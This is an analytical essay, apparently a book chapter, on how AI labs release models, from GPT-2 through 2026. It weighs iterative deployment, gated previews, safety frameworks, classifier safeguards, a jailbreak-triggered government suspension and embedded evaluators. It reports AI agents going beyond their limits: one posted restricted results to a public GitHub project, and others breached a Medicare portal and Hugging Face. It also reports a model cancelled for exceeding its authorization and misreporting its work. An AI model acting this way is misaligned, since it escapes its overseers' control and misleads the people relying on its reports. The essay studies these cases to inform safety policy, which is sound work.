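OpenAI didn't say how many people had used the model, how many incidents occurred or what share the monitor caught, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement was. The retest also covered only situations that OpenAI had already seen. But the episode is good evidence that a laboratory can learn from real use without opening a model to everyone. Employees brought their own long and complicated tasks, which the test writers had not foreseen, and OpenAI could stop the trial as soon as something went wrong.

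Even while the model was kept inside the company, some of its actions reached the public. OpenAI had told it to post the results of one task only on the company's internal messaging system, but it got round the restrictions and also submitted them to a public project on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people working on the same problem had already seen it, and several used the method in their own entries.

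## Is early public release a safety measure or an experiment on the public?

OpenAI found the faults in its long-running agent by letting employees use it. The company has argued for years that learning from real use makes AI safer. It releases successive systems early so that it can learn from each one about the next, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Critics say the policy pushes competitors to cut corners and makes people test subjects without their consent.

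### From GPT-2 to the API

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and declined to release it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing emails. It instead published a version about a twelfth of the size as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and said it was not sure the decision was right. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

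OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It also gave research partners early access to the two largest. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI took the small size of the last increase as a reason to publish. But this reasoning can justify any number of small steps without anyone asking whether the total increase is acceptable. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2022, when it compared ChatGPT with models already in use.

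Other partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it had no logs from downloaded copies. Withholding the model had also delayed replication only for a limited time. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Conor Leahy announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI.

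OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently. In June 2020 it kept the weights and let selected programmers use the model through an API. OpenAI said it could not anticipate every consequence and would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or radicalization. It considered this "inherently safer" than publishing a model because it could adjust access later, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release, and had limited the risk by starting with the weakest version. With GPT-3, it could observe how people used the model and change their access in response.

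Two years later, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malware. The hundreds of people and groups it had stopped from misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, but a pilot study found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts that draw attention to misleading material might be the greater risk.

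This is good evidence that use can show a laboratory that its fears were mistaken, as well as its hopes. OpenAI gave examples of misuse without a breakdown, so it is harder to judge how common each kind was. In *Best practices for deploying language models* (June 2022), OpenAI and two other developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, recommended that companies publicly disclose what they learn about safety and misuse. Disclosure matters to the case for early release because lessons kept inside one company can't help anyone else prepare.

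### What has to be true for the policy to work

OpenAI explained the reasoning behind its policy in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, it wrote, developers could only practise for AGI by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had with GPT-2. OpenAI now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and it believed the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

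In July 2026, after the trouble with its long-running agent, OpenAI restated the policy more cautiously. It still held that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, but it now stressed starting with limited, monitored access and being able to pause or roll back. It also warned that the failures its tests miss "may carry greater consequences" as models take on longer tasks.

The argument that early public release is a safety measure assumes that progress is gradual, failures are small enough to correct, lessons from one system apply to the next, and society needs time to adapt.

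The evidence that progress is gradual is mixed. Average performance has improved fairly smoothly, but some abilities, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, appeared suddenly. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 among several releases that felt like jumps. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. The long-running agent's unusual persistence supports his doubt.

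Developers have been able to correct most chatbot failures so far. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and it could cut off people who misused GPT-3. But fixing a system doesn't undo the harm it has already done, and a record of small failures is little guide to what a more capable system might do. OpenAI partly accepts this, writing in the 2025 statement that a future model's risks might become unacceptable, and that it might then limit access to trusted users or release only the model's outputs.

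Lessons carry over best between similar systems. Prompts from ChatGPT's users helped OpenAI train GPT-4, another chatbot, to refuse harmful requests. GPT-2 was a poorer guide to GPT-3. OpenAI had found no strong evidence that people were misusing GPT-2, but within two and a half years it had caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3. In 2019 it had correctly predicted that more coherent models would attract more misuse, but it did not correctly predict the kind of misuse. In 2025 it described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive".

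Hardly anyone disputes that society needs time to adapt, but early release gives people time only if the right people see the system early. Programmers had used ChatGPT's underlying models for almost a year when schools began banning it, and that year had done little for teachers. Published research can also give people a warning. In 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, the Cornell researchers reported that 72% of one group found its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. (A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would.)

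### Who has to prove what?

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the 2025 statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. Brundage, who had been closely involved in that release, wrote that it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said none of the caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

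The record mostly supports Brundage. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing ordinary near-term dangers such as spam and fake news. But Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that a field that succeeded in building AGI would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating its own. GPT-2's release was therefore partly a rehearsal for AGI, as the 2025 statement suggests. That doesn't contradict Brundage, since people can rehearse for something they expect to arrive gradually.

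Brundage was more worried about the future than about the historical record. He thought the passage put the burden of proof on anyone who raised a worry, by treating worries as "alarmist" unless very strong evidence showed that the danger was close. Without such evidence, he thought, the company would keep releasing systems. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

The burden of proof matters because a short record of launches without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a company has made ten such launches. If every launch carries the same risk, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 26% per launch, with 95% confidence. The risk could be higher still if the next system is more dangerous than the last. A company that demands proof of danger before holding back will go ahead with the eleventh launch, but one that demands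 proof of safety will first need evidence from tests or a more limited release.

In the same statement, OpenAI wrote that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize" and promised to start on safeguards while a danger is still far off, so it did not adopt the rule that Brundage feared, at least in writing. His complaint is therefore about what the account of GPT-2 might encourage people at the company to do. Mowshowitz made the related point that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. Nobody knew in February 2019 what people would do with the model, and a cautious decision can be right even when the danger never appears.

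### The effect on competitors

A launch can also make AI less safe by changing what other companies do. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET paper co-written by Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, makes this argument. The paper is about costly signals, meaning statements or actions that make the sender lose something if it doesn't follow through. Forgoing revenue for the sake of safety gives outsiders a better reason to believe that a company cares about safety than merely saying so, which requires no sacrifice.

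The paper contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic held back an early version of its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable one. According to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Anthropic showed by waiting that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have set off. The paper also reports that Google created a fast track for its internal reviews after ChatGPT appeared.

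Sam Altman objected to Toner's publishing the criticism. In an email seen by the New York Times and described in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, he told colleagues that the paper had put the company at risk during a federal investigation, and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". He didn't answer the claim that ChatGPT had lowered standards elsewhere. Toner defended the piece as an academic paper. The dispute contributed to the board's brief dismissal of Altman that November.

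ChatGPT's popularity alarmed Google, even if, as OpenAI could have argued, the chatbot gave competitors little new technology to match. No amount of red teaming would have predicted that alarm. Mowshowitz calls the launch a "starting gun" and argues that its effect on competitors had little to do with whether progress is gradual. If he is right, early release can use up the time it is meant to give society to adapt.

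How much time the launch used up is uncertain, because Altman had hoped to beat a competitor to market, and another company might have set off the same race a few months later. Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent the race, because one company's launch was enough to start it. Restraint is also hard to keep up. In 2026 Anthropic weakened a central safety commitment as competition grew, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

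Sceptics doubt that holding a model back is a sacrifice. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sees a repeated routine of "scare, hype, release" in AI companies' warnings since GPT-2. The idea of costly signals is that restraint is better evidence of good intentions when a company gives up more. Withholding GPT-2 won OpenAI headlines and lost it few customers, so it was weak evidence. Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude was stronger evidence, because it left the market open to ChatGPT.

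### Test subjects who never saw the page

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of dangers from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public", and that no other industry could do the same. The second claim goes too far, because companies have introduced many technologies without knowing all their effects, and internet companies ran experiments on users long before ChatGPT. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) discusses one in which Facebook studied how emotions spread among its users.

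The philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a more careful way to judge such experiments in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He starts from the "control dilemma", which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel thinks prediction can't solve the problem, because surprises are likely however hard people try. He prefers that people introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust, which is close to OpenAI's argument. But he concludes that anyone who does this is running an experiment on society and has obligations to its subjects.

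In medicine, researchers ask each subject for informed consent. Van de Poel finds this unworkable for new technologies. Nobody can list everyone a technology might affect, a single refusal could block a large public benefit, and the information people need to give informed consent may not exist yet. In the example of the almond cake, the visitor accepted the chatbot's terms of use, but her allergic sister, who might eat the cake, never saw them.

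He therefore derives 16 conditions from the broader principles behind medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. The conditions can be applied to ChatGPT's launch, though he wrote them seven years earlier.

| Van de Poel's condition | Did ChatGPT's launch meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits | Partly. OpenAI had tested it privately but could have run a longer trial |
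| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Mostly. OpenAI reviewed conversations and told users not to share sensitive details |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Yes. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and soon updated it |
| 4. Harm contained as far as reasonably possible | Partly. The model refused many harmful requests, but users got round this |
| 5. Deliberate, gradual growth | No. Anyone could join, and a million people did within five days |
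| 6. Flexibility, without lock-in | Partly. The model was easy to change, but the service soon became hard to withdraw |
| 7. No damage to society's resilience | Unclear |
| 8. Reasonable hope of social benefit | Yes |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Doubtful. The board learned of the launch on Twitter |
| 10. Informed subjects | Users were, but third parties were not |
| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | No. OpenAI made the decision alone |
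| 12. Subjects' influence over the experiment | Slight. Users could rate replies but had no say in how OpenAI ran the trial |
| 13. Freedom to withdraw | Users could leave, but teachers still received essays written with ChatGPT |
| 14. Protection or special benefit for vulnerable people | Doubtful. The launch notices gave everyone the same warnings |
| 15. Fair sharing of benefits and hazards | Doubtful. OpenAI gained data and customers, while schools had to deal with the cheating |
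| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | Partly. OpenAI could correct the model but not every effect of a bad answer |

The launch did best on the conditions that depend on control of the software and worst on those that give other people a say. Van de Poel warns against using the list as a checklist, since each condition is a duty that a stronger reason can override, so the number of failures doesn't settle whether OpenAI acted wrongly. The lack of democratic approval is easier to excuse than the rapid growth, because OpenAI could hardly have obtained approval in 2022, when no public body in the United States had the job of approving chatbots. It could have limited new accounts, which would have kept most of the research value and reduced the load on its overloaded servers.

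An outside review board, similar to what Miller and colleagues had recommended after Tay, could have made up for part of what was missing. The board would have had to consider users and also other people, such as teachers and allergic sisters. OpenAI would have had to write down in advance what it wanted to learn and what would make it stop.

### The case against secrecy

Supporters of early release can reply that keeping systems secret until laboratories consider them finished is also an experiment, and a worse one, because the public would then meet a far more capable system all at once. Users would have had no practice at spotting its mistakes, schools and courts would have no rules for it, and few outside researchers would have studied it. Developers would also have spent years guarding against the wrong dangers, as OpenAI did when it limited the length of GPT-3's output. Van de Poel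 gives an example from nanotechnology, where people worried about tiny robots that would copy themselves until they consumed the planet, and paid less attention to more likely problems.

This is a strong argument against secrecy, which few of the critics want. Brundage defended a staged release, and Anthropic's delay lasted only until a competitor had launched. A laboratory can warn society without exposing everyone at once by publishing its test results, giving outside researchers access and admitting the public gradually. Trager complained that OpenAI had not shown that its new standards were better than its earlier ones, and Nolan noted that the 2025 statement did not mention staged deployment.

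Small trials have drawbacks too, as Google's narrow test of LaMDA showed. A laboratory that widens access in stages will still discover some faults only at the last stage, when the whole public is exposed to them. The earlier stages can make those faults less likely to be common or easy to provoke.

### Can anyone undo the worst failure?

Supporters and critics of early release both accept that tests miss faults and that public use reveals some of them. They disagree mainly about whether the worst possible outcome of a launch could be reversed.

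If a laboratory makes 20 launches, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 18%. That risk is acceptable if the failure is a chatbot that insults people, because the laboratory can apologize and retrain the model, and it learns from the other launches. The same risk is intolerable if the failure is a disaster that nobody can undo, because the lesson comes too late. People who agree on every probability will therefore think the critics timid or OpenAI reckless depending on which kind of failure they imagine.

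Reversibility also depends on what a person is trying to reverse. OpenAI can restore an earlier version of a chatbot in a day, but nobody can recall published weights. Correcting the almond cake recipe won't help a sister who has already eaten the cake. Switching ChatGPT off in December 2022 would have stopped its false answers, but Google would still have known that millions of people wanted a chatbot. Van de Poel's last condition requires compensation when harm is irreversible, which makes sense for one injured person but not for harm to society as a whole.

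For most chatbots so far, the evidence favours OpenAI's view. The chatbots' failures have hurt some people, but developers could correct the systems and learned things from real use that their tests had missed. The case is much weaker for a system that can act by itself or help someone break into a computer network, since switching off the model afterwards doesn't return stolen data. Mowshowitz, who supports iterative deployment at present, thinks it is good only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

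By 2026 laboratories had begun to make that judgement. In April Anthropic published a system card for a model it would not release to the public because of its hacking abilities, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. In June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organizations vetted by the US government, but said that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported.

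## When do laboratories now keep a new model from the public?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each kept a new flagship model from the public, some for a few days and others permanently. Anthropic and OpenAI worried mainly that people would use their models for hacking. OpenAI also cancelled one model because it gave inaccurate accounts of its own work, and Anthropic switched off another model three days after launch because of a US government order. Most of these decisions depended on kinds of testing that Meta had not done before it released Galactica, which was online for three days.

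### From a list of faults to a rule for launching

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. In between, more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and chemistry checked whether it gave dangerous answers. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could gather money and copy itself to other computers without help. The center concluded that GPT-4 was bad at this, though it tested early versions and gave them no special training for the task. OpenAI described the work in a system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests, known risks and safeguards.

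GPT-4's system card listed faults but set no level of danger at which OpenAI would have cancelled the launch. Companies began to set such levels in safety frameworks, which Anthropic and OpenAI first published in late 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A framework names a dangerous ability, such as hacking, and describes how capable a model must be to do serious harm with it. It then lists the safeguards such a model needs. In OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development as well.

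GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The rating means the model might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests, then released the model first to selected organizations on 3 September 2026. The framework therefore affected a launch, but the company that wants to sell the model also writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can change the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added to the framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

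Outside testing grew over the same period. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test models, and in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that specializes in testing models for deceptive behaviour. It also spends about 27 pages on whether people can monitor the model, partly by reading its written reasoning. Such cards are now so long that Mowshowitz, reviewing a later one in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), skipped the parts that looked as he expected.

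The growth was uneven, and in 2025 some reports came late or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published its report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a report in August. Other researchers can still use a late report, but people who must decide in the first weeks whether to rely on the model have to do so without it.

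Testers were also getting less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By the time a developer releases such a model, it must have published a report stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can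 seek up to $1 million in penalties for a violation.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the serious risks they find, and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, a developer normally sends the EU's AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines.

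Neither law requires a laboratory to get permission before releasing a model. In California, a developer can publish worrying results and release the model the same day, as long as it has been truthful and has followed its own framework. A laboratory that cancels a model doesn't have to publish a release report on it. But large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

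### Why Anthropic kept Mythos back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Willison noted that day that Mythos was a general-purpose model, but that Anthropic considered its hacking abilities strong enough that the software industry needed time to prepare. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company as saying that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

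The first users were 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, named after the programme, calls this arrangement a "gated research preview". Anthropic offers participants up to $100 million in free use. OpenAI had used nearly the same label for ChatGPT, which anyone could open in a browser.

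The argument for the restriction is that defenders need a head start. If everyone gets the model on the same day, an attacker can use a newly found flaw immediately, while the software's owner still has to confirm it, write a fix and get customers to install it. By early June, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic now considered the bottleneck to be checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. It expected many competitors to have similar models within six to 12 months, so the head start was short.

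On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, adding power, water and healthcare companies. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organizations by how many people an attack could affect is sensible when places are scarce, but it leaves out small suppliers, such as one whose software runs a single region's clinics. About 200 organizations had now been invited, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would probably need such tools.

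Anthropic also wrote in that announcement that it couldn't open the model to everyone because general release would need very strong safeguards against misuse, which no developer, to its knowledge, had yet built. One week later, it began selling the public access to a model of the same class.

### Fable 5's first three days

That model was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards as the strongest the company had used and reports that it had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. This may explain how Anthropic got from "yet to develop" to a public release in a week, since the safeguards must have been nearly finished when it wrote the earlier announcement.

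Safety classifiers that block requests related to hacking were among the most important safeguards. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which left a margin of safety if users found ways to trick them. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, real harm begins at 70, and the classifier blocks anything above 40. A user then finds a trick that lowers every score by 20. Requests that deserve a score between 40 and 60 now get through, but these are not dangerous enough to cause real harm. A request that deserves 75 gets 55 and is still blocked. The drawback is that the classifier also blocks honest users' harmless questions that score between 40 and 70.

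Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

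On 12 June, a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's client note, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider how they would verify their users' identities.

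The government cited national security, but its letter gave no specific details. Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that when the controls ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and bring the whole US government into agreement. Anthropic had launched the model without a licence, although the word "approve" suggests one.

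Anthropic complied but objected that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It believed that every model on the market has such jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued that this order met none of those conditions.

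The published evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The officials behind the order could reply that a narrow gap in the safeguards deserves more concern when the model is unusually capable, since someone might widen it. More hours of pre-launch testing could not have settled this disagreement. The testers had looked mainly for a universal jailbreak, while the government acted on a narrow one, and nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a recall.

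On 26 June the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July after nearly three weeks offline. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. A persistent user could still get an occasional answer, but Anthropic expects such answers to be too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

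When the classifier blocks a request, the software sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's own tests. If those tests were right, the new classifier did more to end the dispute than to keep information from attackers.

Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the technique. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 at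 the US government's request, so the government was influencing launches at both companies at once.

### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and use it in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. On 28 September, it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" or in how it told users about its work.

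Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous model on tests of both faults. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for directions. In the quoted remarks, Jain names the faults but doesn't say how far the model fell short.

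A public demo would have been a poor way to find the second fault. If an agent reports that it has tested a program when it hasn't, the user sees a finished job and presses thumbs-up. A model that gives more convincing false accounts will therefore get better ratings. A laboratory can catch this by setting a task, recording what the agent does and comparing the record with the agent's report.

The decision is also fairly good evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously, because it gave up a planned launch shortly before its developer conference. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released a successor to the cancelled model seven weeks later. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution, since one of its agents had got into Australia's Medicare portal in June and its agents had breached the AI company Hugging Face in July.

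OpenAI tested the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for biological, chemical and hacking abilities and for its ability to speed up AI research before releasing it on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on deception. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other areas. It still released the model, with safeguards, so a high rating doesn't by itself keep a model from the public. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved, which blocking dangerous requests would not have fixed.

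SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the separate safety classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, which earlier models had refused more often. OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. SecureBio received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

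The outside test led to a fix, but the fault probably never put users at risk, because every version with its full safeguards had refused the requests throughout. SecureBio had only 18 days for its testing, including just a week with the updated candidates, whereas some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities had taken two months to appear.

### Google's two-week delay

On 30 September, two days after OpenAI confirmed its cancellation, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but withheld it from the public, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). The restriction lasted 13 days. Google had already promised in its announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), that the model would be "rolling out soon", so the delay was closer to a short staged release than to OpenAI's cancellation.

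Argon has been on general sale since 13 October. Developers and businesses can use it through Google's API, and consumers need a Pro or Ultra subscription to use it in the Gemini app, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). On the same day, Google added hundreds of partners to its Fairwind Program, which gives selected governments and companies advanced models for cyber defence.

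Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants and allows risky tasks, such as analysing malware, only for defence or academic research. Partners must limit access to their own security teams, keep track of who uses the models, and not share or resell access. These rules make it easier to trace misuse to a person, which Meta could hardly have done with an anonymous visitor to BlenderBot 3.

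### Evaluators inside the companies

A tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks can't see how the company trained it or what went wrong during training. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their companies.

On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

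OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator and has legal powers, METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The right to publish without a veto is still a large improvement on a system card, in which the company chooses what to include, but its value depends on the redactions. Removing a technical detail that would help a competitor does little harm to readers, but removing the number of incidents could hide the main finding. An agreed scope has a similar weakness, since an evaluator assigned to study deception may not be able to follow up a worrying sign about hacking.

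### What has taken the place of open demos?

Open demos gave laboratories questions from unselected members of the public. For their most capable models, companies now get much of their early evidence from selected partners, their own employees and outside evaluators. They combine this with records of how people used earlier models.

Partners can show what a model can do when experts use it. The thousands of flaws that Glasswing's members found are far stronger evidence of Mythos' abilities than a set of practice problems would be. But these partners are security teams working on software they want to protect. They have no reason to trick the model into attacking a stranger, and Google's terms forbid Fairwind partners from doing so. A company could therefore run a partner programme for a year without learning how well its public safeguards withstand hostile users or how the model talks to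 a lonely teenager.

Employees bring long, realistic tasks, and OpenAI found its persistent agent's faults through internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, it also applied Deployment Simulation, which replays old conversations, to its staff's work with Codex. Replaying this work should help OpenAI forecast faults in programming, but it is much less informative about medical questions or homework. Staff at an AI company are also better than most users at writing instructions and spotting errors.

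Internal use can also harm people outside the company, as the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents show, so laboratories need safeguards even on models they don't release. OpenAI later wrote that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, the agents had been running with weaker safeguards than the models available to customers.

Outside evaluators are more independent and often know more about a particular danger. But they miss faults outside their subject, and they may test a version that the company later changes. Six days after GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI added a note to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", a caution that also applies to outsiders' tests.

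The public still contributes to safety testing, but mostly by using the companies' products. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests that users had sent to its existing services and on requests from human red teamers. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy it admits has hurt it with customers. It also opened a programme for security researchers to report new jailbreaks. These records are larger than BlenderBot 3's, but the companies keep them private.

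### The models that still launch openly

Companies still release most new models to the public, and often release smaller ones quickly. Shao (2026) reported in September that Google had released four of its small Flash models in 106 days, while its flagship was repeatedly delayed. Companies handled each flagship release differently.

| Model | Who got it first | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
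| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organizations | Never public; vetted organizations can use its successor, Mythos 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, June | The public | Back since 1 July, with newer public versions since |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Selected organizations | Released more widely, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted |
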